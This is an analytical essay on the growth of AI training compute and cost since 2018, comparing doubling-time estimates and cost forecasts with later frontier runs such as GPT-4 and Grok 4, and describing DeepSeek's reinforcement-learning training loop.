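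Developers can also move on to a harder task. Berner and colleagues report that a game of Go lasts about 150 moves, while OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2. If a new method needed a tenth as many games but each game was 133 times as long, developers would have to compute about 13 times as many moves as before.

A company in a hurry might also use some of the saving to finish training sooner, even though this takes more compute overall. In Berner and colleagues' tests, processing eight times as much data per update made early learning about 2.5 times as fast, so the system needed about 3.2 times as much data, and roughly 3.2 times as much compute, to reach the same level.

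Hernandez and Brown's estimate for the whole field suggests that efficiency gains had offset little of the growth in training compute by 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold rise in training compute since 2012 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency on ImageNet over the same years, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this estimate speculative because it applies a gain in image recognition to every large system. Compute doubled 18.2 times and efficiency 4.6 times, so efficiency would have had to double about four times as often to keep the compute of the largest runs constant.

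Hernandez and Brown thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low, because it leaves out the improvements that first make a task possible. They guessed that scaling up DQN to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody would have paid for such a run in 2016. Without more efficient methods, developers would probably have used less compute on Go, because they would not have tried to reach that level.

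## New measurements that put the doubling time near six months

Because of self-play, AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than other systems of its time that every later estimate of the doubling time depends on how the analyst handles it. Between 2021 and 2024, several researchers repeated OpenAI's analysis with newer systems and got doubling times from about five months to more than two years, mainly because they chose different systems and years.

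### Comparing only the record holders

The slowest growth appears in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, in which Alex Lyzhov added newer systems to OpenAI's chart. He counted about ten doublings of the largest run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one in the following three years. By his estimates, GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues summarise his findings as a doubling time of more than two years.

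That figure is very imprecise. A 1.5-fold rise in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 means a doubling time of four and a half years. If AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, the doubling time would be 2.7 years. When compute has doubled less than once, small errors in either compute figure change the result a great deal.

Some errors were large. An earlier calculation for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had given 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly in line with OpenAI's trend. In the comments on his post, Lyzhov argued that it wrongly assumed that each of 600 agents had trained for the full 14 days. He estimated 2 × 10^23 FLOP instead. A reader then lowered this to 6 × 10^22, because Lyzhov had confused single TPU chips with boards that hold several.

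Still, growth clearly slowed. Lyzhov estimated that by the spring of 2021, a run would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to stay on the old trend. Counting 3.4-month doublings from AlphaGo Zero gives about 2,700 times, so his estimate, if anything, understated the slowdown.

### More systems and more years

In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim fitted a line to 45 systems released between 2012 and mid-2021 and found a doubling time of 6.2 months. When he used only the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, he got 3.6 months. When a reader asked why his main result differed from OpenAI's, Heim said he thought the choice of systems and a real slowdown had both contributed.

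Heim then worked with Sevilla and others on a larger dataset of 123 "milestone" systems. To qualify, a system had to advance the state of the art and also be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. To estimate the uncertainty in their trends, Sevilla and colleagues repeated each fit on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2.

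In the new data, the 31 systems from the period OpenAI studied gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's estimate, based on 15 systems, was therefore nearly right for those years. From AlexNet to early 2022, the doubling time was 5.7 months.

Growth after AlphaZero looks only slightly slower on its own, with a doubling every 4.5 months compared with 3.7 before. The two periods combine to give a longer doubling time of 5.7 months because the second trend line starts well below the end of the first. The first reaches about 10^21 FLOP and the second begins at 5 × 10^19, a 20-fold drop that cancels more than four doublings. Researchers probably hadn't started using less compute. The dataset has 62 systems from the four years after AlphaZero and only 31 from the five years before, and many of the additional ones were modest in size. A trend through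 all notable systems is therefore a poor basis for a claim about the largest runs, since it depends partly on how many small systems the database includes.

### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to separate the largest systems from the rest. In their account, large companies began spending much more on a few projects in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and these formed a second trend about 100 times above the first. Their main results were:

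| Systems | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before deep learning | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

They first picked the large-scale systems by eye, then found a rule that reproduced their choice. Under this rule, a system's training compute had to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems from around the same time, on a logarithmic scale. The exact threshold has little effect on the doubling time. Lowering it to 0.54 raises the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32, but the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

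A steady ten-month trend is still a doubtful description of these systems. Training compute doubled every 3.0 months among the seven released up to AlphaZero and every 8.7 months among the later ones. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the data could also be read as a single trend that slowed after 2017, and said they weren't confident in the division.

They also measured growth using only the systems that set a new record for compute. For the seven such systems from 2016 to 2022, their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months, although their text gives a year. Excluding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master raises the number of record holders to nine, because some later systems had used less compute than those two. The compute of these nine systems doubled every 7.5 months and followed a straight line much more closely.

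Splitting the data by field gave doubling times of 6.0 months for vision and 4.8 months for language. The data for games were too scattered to show whether compute was growing at all. This is a problem for OpenAI's original chart, where the highest points were systems that played games.

### A bend in the line

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, found that a bent line describes the same history better than a straight one, with growth slowing after about 2017. He kept only systems that had used at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder, and compared the two lines using statistical criteria that penalise the bent line for its extra parameters. By one criterion, the odds that the straight line was better were one in fifty million.

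Lohn suspected that diminishing returns were already discouraging companies from training larger models, noting that the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. But compute can still grow quickly over longer gaps if each model uses much more than the last. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about 65 times as much compute, which is a doubling every 5.6 months.

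Epoch AI measured the growth again in 2024, using 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, more than three times as many as before. Across all of them, compute grew 4.1× a year up to May 2024, doubling every 5.9 months. For frontier models, which Epoch AI now defined as those among the ten largest when released, compute grew 5.3× a year, doubling every 5.0 months. Frontier growth also slowed around 2018, to 4.2× a year.

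The new definition accounts for part of the difference from the 2022 study. On the same data, the old rule of 0.76 standard deviations gives growth of 3.7× a year instead of 5.3×. The size of the top group hardly matters, since any size from 5 to 20 gives between 5.2× and 5.4×.

Compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017, doubling every 3.7 months. That rate is close to OpenAI's trend, but it includes a period of catching up. Language models started far below the largest game and image systems and reached their level around 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest language models grew about 5× a year.

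### The compute overhang

One explanation Epoch AI offers for the fast growth before 2018 is a "compute overhang", meaning that early deep-learning experiments used much less computing than was already available. Once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could quickly scale up their runs with existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get.

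This fits OpenAI's 2018 observation that companies already owned far more chips than anyone used for training. The history of language models also gives it some support, because their training compute grew very fast only until it matched that of the largest existing runs.

But the threshold is not sharp. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 120 Nvidia V100 chips running for a month, using Lyzhov's assumptions of 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and 33 per cent utilisation. Many companies could have managed that, and AlphaGo Zero had already used 16 times as much compute in 2017. Epoch AI says it is not confident in the explanation and that its data can't identify the cause. It can only place the bend somewhere between October 2016 and August 2019.

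Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes for slow growth among the largest systems: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of dividing a model among many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The shortage came too late to have started a slowdown in 2018, but it may have prolonged one. The difficulty of dividing a model is close to Epoch AI's explanation, since a dedicated cluster is useful only to a team that can keep all its chips busy.

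### With and without AlphaGo

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown 4.2× a year since 2018 leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3×. Both are very high points just before the fitted line bends in 2018, so they pull the line up there and make growth look faster before 2018 and slower after.

The choice of starting point also changes the doubling time when only two systems are compared. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero 65 months earlier, which implies a doubling every 9.3 months. Measured from the image classifier ResNeXt-101, which used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP in May 2018, compute rose 2,300-fold in 58 months, a doubling every 5.2 months.

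In a second version of the fit, Epoch AI let the line jump to a new level at the break as well as change its slope. Growth since the break in 2018 then depends on two choices:

| | Change of slope only | Change of slope and a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 4.2× a year (5.8 months) | 4.8× a year (5.3 months) |
| With both | 3.3× a year (7.0 months) | 4.35× a year (5.7 months) |

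A jump lets the later part of the line start at its own level, so the AlphaGo systems no longer raise its starting point. By Epoch AI's scores for the four fits, the jump fits better when the AlphaGo systems are included, by 6.3 points on a scale where Lohn counts 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Without them, the simple bend fits better, but by only 1.7 points, which Lohn would call insignificant. Using the better-fitting form for each dataset, growth since 2018 is 4.35× a year with AlphaGo and 4.2× without. The gap between 3.3× and 4.2× comes from fitting the simple bend to both datasets.

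Epoch AI excluded these self-play systems because it considers them untypical of modern machine learning. That is reasonable for predicting the size of the next language model, but less so for testing OpenAI's claim, which was about the largest runs of any kind and used AlphaGo Zero as its endpoint.

Epoch AI's current database lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of the usual figure. This is close to the 6 × 10^20 FLOP that the 40-day run needed for learning alone, so the new entry may leave out the self-play. By that count, AlphaGo Zero used less compute than Google's 2016 translation system and was not an outlier. Whether to include it would then depend on whether generating training data through self-play counts as part of training.

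### A check against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI tested its rates by starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 and calculating how large the leading models of 2023 should have been. This is a retrodiction, a "prediction" of something that has already happened. Its own estimates were about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's results, and the last row applies OpenAI's trend in the same way:

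| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5× a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

Growth of 4× to 5× a year gives a range that includes the training compute of both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while OpenAI's trend overestimates them 14-fold and 33-fold. But the data used to estimate the 4× to 5× rate already included both models, which weakens the test. Epoch AI acknowledged that a forecaster with only the data available before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates give between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The true figure lies inside that range, but the top of the range is nearly nine times the bottom.

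Both models' compute figures are rough, but even an error of a factor of 3 in Gemini Ultra's would only change the doubling time since GPT-3 from 5.7 months to 4.7 or 7.3, which is still longer than the 3.4 months of the earlier trend.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip:

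| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | about 27% |

The shares come from logarithms because the three factors multiply. The product of the factors is 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× Epoch AI measured directly, because developers don't disclose all three quantities for every model. For models with all three disclosed, the combined growth was 4.3× a year. Chips may also have worked at a slightly higher fraction of their peak speed each year, but only 22 models had usable figures for this.

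The split depends somewhat on which models are included. If the sample is the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, using more chips accounts for 48 per cent of the growth. If the data start in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×.

Faster chips thus account for about the same share as they did between AlexNet and Xception. Longer runs are the least sustainable of the three sources. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are seldom worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It also estimates that frontier runs will reach this length around 2027. If run length had stayed constant since 2018 and the other two sources had grown as they did, compute would have grown about 2.7× a year, doubling about every eight months.

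### Extending the 2018 trend to 2025

The clearest test of OpenAI's trend is to continue it for several more years. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 93 months later, in July 2025. At one doubling every 3.4 months:

93 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 27.4 doublings

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^27.4 ≈ 3 × 10^31 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That is roughly 55,000 times less compute than a run on the old trend would have used. At the same efficiency, a run on that trend would have needed about three billion H100s for half a year.

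Training compute grew about 3,100-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, which is 11.6 doublings, or one every eight months. The estimate for Grok 4 relies on vague public statements by xAI. If each chip had a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip-hours and total compute imply a utilisation of 56 per cent, which is near the top of the usual range. But even if the total were wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the doubling time would be between 7 and 9.3 months.

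| From | To | Doublings | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | 18.4 | 61 | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | Grok 4 | 11.6 | 93 | 8.0 months |
| AlexNet | Grok 4 | 30.0 | 154 | 5.1 months |

AlphaGo Zero makes growth look fast in the first period and slow in the second. It doesn't affect the average doubling time of 5.1 months in the last row, which depends only on AlexNet and Grok 4.

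## What the largest runs came to cost, against the forecasts

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked again how long OpenAI's trend could last. Their paper has the same title as OpenAI's analysis, *AI and Compute*. They named three limits that would soon end the 3.4-month doubling: the cost of training, the supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of coordinating very many processors. They thought it almost certain that developers couldn't manage all three well enough to keep up that rate.

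### CSET's projection

Lohn and Musser based their cost estimates on the price of renting Google's TPU chips. At the advertised top speed, one petaflop/s-day took about 57 hours and cost about $450. Their main projection assumed that this price would stay constant, that the chips would always run at top speed, and that developers could rent as many as they wanted. The assumption about speed makes the estimates too low. This method gives a cost of $1.65 million for GPT-3, though Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably closer. They preferred low estimates to avoid exaggerating the coming slowdown.

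By the end of 2021, a model on their trend line would have taken just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. From then on, the cost would double every 3.4 months:

| Cost of one run on the trend line | What else cost that much | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | Finding the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
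| $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | October 2024 |
| More than US GDP | – | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would have delayed the projected date only slightly. If the price of computing halved every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026 instead of June, and if the price halved every two years, in May 2027. Errors in the benchmarks also make little difference. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2 per cent of GDP a year, while Carey had put NASA's peak budget at about 0.5 per cent, but with Carey's figure the trend would have passed Apollo only seven months earlier. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

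The paper's own numbers suggest that growth had slowed. When OpenAI released GPT-3, the paper's trend line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, more than five times what GPT-3 had used. The paper states elsewhere that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but it also reports a 600,000-fold rise in compute from AlexNet to GPT-3, which is one doubling every 4.8 months. The trend line was also low, since a line with the same slope starting from AlphaGo Zero would have reached about a million petaflop/s-days by GPT-3's release, some 50 times higher.

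For the second limit, Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year and replaced them after three years. By December 2025, a run on the trend line would have needed all of those chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would have postponed that date by only a year. They suspected that they had overestimated the supply, and they were right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Even if all of that capacity had run for three years at 40 per cent utilisation, it would have performed about 7 × 10^9 petaflop/s-days, less than half of the 1.8 × 10^10 that the trend line would have reached by the end of 2025.

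The third limit arises because the largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers have to split them across chips that must keep exchanging results. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, took 280 chips. Its layers were spread over 35 servers, and the eight chips in each server shared the work of each layer there. Lohn and Musser called the resulting traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted developers could divide the work much further.

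This limit proved the weakest of the three. Megatron-Turing NLG used 4,480 chips in 2021. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 newer chips in 2024.

### How Epoch AI measured the costs

Carey and CSET had both multiplied a trend in compute by a price. In January 2023 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI instead estimated the cost of 124 individual systems published between 2009 and 2022, using the formula

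cost = training compute ÷ (FLOP/s per dollar of hardware × utilisation × working life)

He assumed a utilisation of 35 per cent and a working life of two years. He estimated how much computing speed a dollar buys from a trend fitted to 470 graphics processors, and for 48 of the systems he also used the price of the actual chip. Combining the two methods, he estimated that costs had grown 3.1× a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.3× to 3.6×.

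For 25 large-scale systems, however, Cottier found that costs grew only 1.6× a year (1.3× to 2.5×). He thought the evidence was strong enough to conclude that costs were growing more slowly for the most expensive runs than for notable systems in general, as CSET had led him to expect. He also noted that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which came near the start of the period, made later systems look less extreme.

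A larger study by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, changed that picture. It covered 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It drew on 142 hardware prices and calculated the cost of each final run in two ways.

Their preferred method charges a run for the value that its hardware loses during training. Better chips keep appearing, so the study assumes that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value each year. For a run much shorter than a year, the formula is approximately

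amortised cost = value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

A new $100 million cluster that trains one model for 90 days would lose about $8 million of its value, and the study adds the cost of electricity to that. The other method uses cloud rental prices, which also have to cover the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit.

The amortised costs grew by 2.4× a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.0× to 2.9×. The cloud costs were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5× a year (2.1× to 3.1×). Changing the rate at which hardware loses value moved the estimates by 10 to 30 per cent but left the growth rate almost unchanged. The choice of models affected the growth rate more. When Cottier and colleagues picked models by their distance above the general trend, roughly as the 2023 study had done, many early models dropped out and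 growth looked slower. When they left out Google's chips, growth rose to 3.0× a year.

Google had never sold its chips, so they had no market price. Cottier and colleagues valued each at about $5,000, midway on a logarithmic scale between a guess at its manufacturing cost and the price of an equally fast Nvidia chip. Their estimates for single runs are therefore rough, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.3 to 4 times the stated cost for runs on graphics processors and 0.2 to 5 times for runs on Google's chips.

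The two methods could be checked against only two models with known costs. Meta reported $2,500 an hour for training OPT-175B, or about $2 million in all. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. The open model BLOOM cost about $1.2 million, judging by a research grant. The cloud method gave $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million.

Epoch AI has since extended the list of amortised costs. The last column divides compute by cost:

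| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | $3 million | 8 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 5 × 10^17 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | 17 × 10^17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | 8 × 10^17 |
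| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | 10 × 10^17 |

Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but cost less to train, because Google doesn't pay a chip designer's profit on its own chips. At cloud prices, Gemini Ultra cost more. Stanford's AI Index, whose figures Smart AI Trends (2026) repeats, put it at $191 million and GPT-4 at $78 million. Cost estimates for the same Gemini run can therefore differ sixfold.

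Reinforcement learning stands out in the full list for its high cost per operation. OpenAI Five cost about $4 million, twice as much as GPT-3, but used about a fifth of the compute, so each operation cost roughly nine times as much. Older chips and low utilisation may each explain part of the difference.

### Chips, staff and energy

On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the amortised cost of a final training run, other server components 29 per cent, the network connecting the servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. Although energy is a small part of the cost, finding enough power in one place can be difficult.

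Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and researchers, of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of that cost, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. When employee equity is excluded, staff made up 19 to 33 per cent.

The staff figures involve a good deal of guesswork. For every model except Gemini Ultra, the study assumed that the typical listed contributor had spent a fifth of their working time on it. But staff costs seem to have grown about as fast as hardware costs. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of contributors from 25 to 284, while the staff share of the total cost hardly changed.

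### Faster growth in cost, and cheaper chips

Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year, but gives no uncertainty range or method. The list of costs suggests a lower rate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost rose 250-fold in 61 months, or 2.9× a year. Compute rose 1,600-fold over the same period, so by the end a dollar bought about 6.5 times as many operations, an improvement of 44 per cent a year.

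That is close to a separate measurement of chip prices by Epoch AI, which divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It doubled every 1.7 years, slightly faster than in CSET's most optimistic case.

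Almost all of this improvement came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Before then it had grown by only 6 per cent a year, so a developer who bought a cluster in early 2024 got little benefit. Three years with one such jump are a weak basis for extrapolation, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, an improvement of about 49 per cent a year.

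The measure counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation. Published figures for training compute usually count them equally, so a developer who switches to lower precision can increase FLOP per dollar by more than the 49 per cent. Lohn and Musser had also noticed in 2021 that lower precision brought larger gains. At ordinary 32-bit precision, Nvidia's A100 offered only 5 per cent more speed per dollar than the V100 from 2017, but with lower precision the newest chips trained models two to three times as fast. They warned that developers couldn't reduce precision much further without making the models worse.

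### Scoring the forecasts

Carey and CSET didn't expect anyone to pay the costs they calculated. The costs were supposed to show that the trend must end. Comparing them with real runs shows how far the growth in spending fell short of the trend. Carey's column uses his starting cost of $10 million in October 2017 and the corrected growth rates:

| Date | Carey's trend | CSET's trend, constant prices | Most expensive run released by then |
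|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $80 billion to $560 billion | $3.5 billion | $4 million (Megatron-Turing NLG, OpenAI Five) |
| October 2024 | $3 trillion to $44 trillion | $450 billion | $50 million (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| July 2025 | More than $11 trillion | About $3 trillion | $500 million (Grok 4) |

The comparison would hardly change even if the estimates of the real costs were five times too low. CSET's figures are much lower than Carey's mainly because CSET's trend line started lower.

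Cottier's forecasts came much closer. In January 2023 he expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $380 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's $500 million is well inside that interval. He based the $380 million partly on judgement, and it was more accurate than his trend for large-scale systems, which gave $80 million for the start of 2030. He expected costs to grow only 1.6× a year after 2025 and to exceed $233 billion, about 1 per cent of US GDP in 2021, in 2040. Extending the faster trend for all systems would have had costs pass that level in 2032.

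The 2024 study forecast that a publicly announced run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4 cost more than that trend predicted, since growth of 2.4× a year from GPT-4 would have put the largest run at only about $300 million by July 2025. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A larger one may exist, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their most demanding models, according to Stanford HAI.

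### Why the trend ended and spending didn't

The sceptics were right that compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months, but less right about the reason. By October 2022, Carey's trend would have passed his $20 billion ceiling for companies, but the most expensive run had cost only about $4 million. Growth had slowed around 2018, when the largest runs cost a few million dollars at most. Companies that could have paid far more evidently didn't think larger runs were worth it yet, or couldn't put enough chips to use. Carey had allowed for an earlier slowdown by calling his dates upper bounds.

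CSET's expectation that progress would have to come less from growing compute has proved less accurate. The compute of the largest runs rose about 580-fold from Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021 to Grok 4, a doubling every five months. Lohn and Musser had expected growth to slow rather than stop, but they advised policymakers to put researchers' skills ahead of computing power, advice that fitted a much sharper slowdown than the one that followed.

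The slower growth was much easier to pay for. On the 2018 trend, the cost of the largest run would have risen from $10 million to $20 billion in about four years. At 2.4× a year, the same rise takes 8.7 years. Real costs also started lower, so nearly eight years after AlphaGo Zero, Grok 4 still cost only one-fortieth of the $20 billion ceiling. At 2.4× to 3.5× a year, costs would take another three to four years to reach it.

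The spending ceiling also changed. Carey had based it on the research budgets of Amazon and Google because AI companies had little income of their own in 2018. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that developers would struggle to raise enough money unless investors believed that AI's economic returns justified the cost. Revenue growth has since given investors some reason to believe this. According to Epoch AI, after each company first reached $1 billion in annual revenue, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4× a year and Anthropic's grew 10× a year, though Anthropic's growth slowed to 7× a year after July 2025.

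If revenue grows by 3.4× a year and the cost of the largest run by 3.5×, the run takes up an almost constant share of revenue. The collision that Carey predicted would then not happen while both rates last, but growth this fast seldom lasts as companies get larger. AI companies also spend well over their revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute, even though the largest developers plan projects that cost far more than their current profits.

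### Is the final run the right thing to count?

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final training runs. It spent another $1.8 billion on running its models for users.

The $5 billion total involves some guesswork. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If the period was four years, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would be about 7 per cent of it. If the $1 billion was already the full amount for the year, their share would be about 12 per cent. The reports drew on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

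The numerator is less certain, because it depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives a cost of about $390 million. The run would have cost $130 million with all three at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end. Even the highest figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work. That other work may have included large training runs, since Epoch AI counted only models that OpenAI released or announced.

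This also casts some doubt on the 2024 cost study, which assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. OpenAI's total was about ten times the cost of its final runs. The two figures measure different things, because a company's research budget also pays for projects unrelated to any released model. But those projects are part of the cost of staying at the frontier.

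In Carey's calculation, putting a tenth of research computing spending into final runs has the same effect as lowering the ceiling tenfold. A company that can spend $20 billion a year on research computing would have $2 billion for final runs. If costs grow 2.4× to 3.5× a year, they reach that limit about two to two and a half years before they would reach $20 billion. The company could also move money from experiments to the final run, which would let its largest run grow faster than its budget for a while.

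The limit would come even sooner if it depended on the full purchase price of the hardware, because someone has to raise that money before training starts. OpenAI's final run for GPT-4 had an amortised cost of $40 million, but the cluster cost about $800 million to buy. Cottier and colleagues found that purchase costs grew by 2.5× a year. At that rate, the cluster for the largest run would have cost $20 billion by about September 2026.

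Experiments also make the leader's costs a poor guide to what a follower must spend. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can copy what has worked and skip many failed attempts, so final runs should take a larger share of their research computing. That share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, which fits this idea, but 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, which doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12 per cent without them.

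The cost of the final training run can fall while a company's spending rises, as probably happened with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

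## Reinforcement learning on language models, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. As in self-play, the model uses compute to generate its own training data, so a method that needs fewer attempts could again save compute. The possible saving has grown quickly because developers have scaled up this kind of training much faster than pre-training.

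### The training loop

OpenAI has published few details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from its pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3 and turned it into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, 512 in all.
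2. A checker scored each rollout by fixed rules. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases.
3. For each problem, the software subtracted the average reward of the 16 rollouts from each reward and divided the result by their standard deviation.
4. An update made the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely, within limits on how far the probabilities could move.

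Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts solve a problem, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The weight applies to every token in the rollout, including any mistakes made on the way to a right answer. If all 16 rollouts are right or all are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and many other developers use versions of it.

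R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. It went through its problem set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 problems with about 26 rollouts each. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

The model wrote all the solutions it learned from, but not the problems. In Go, the rules and an opponent provide endless new positions, whereas a language model needs suitable tasks with checkable answers. Developers now also use compute to produce some of these tasks. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 tasks for a later model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

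### Where the compute goes

A language model uses about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and about 6 to learn from it, so generation accounts for roughly a quarter of the operations. Playing games took a similar share of the operations for OpenAI Five and nearly all of them for AlphaGo Zero.

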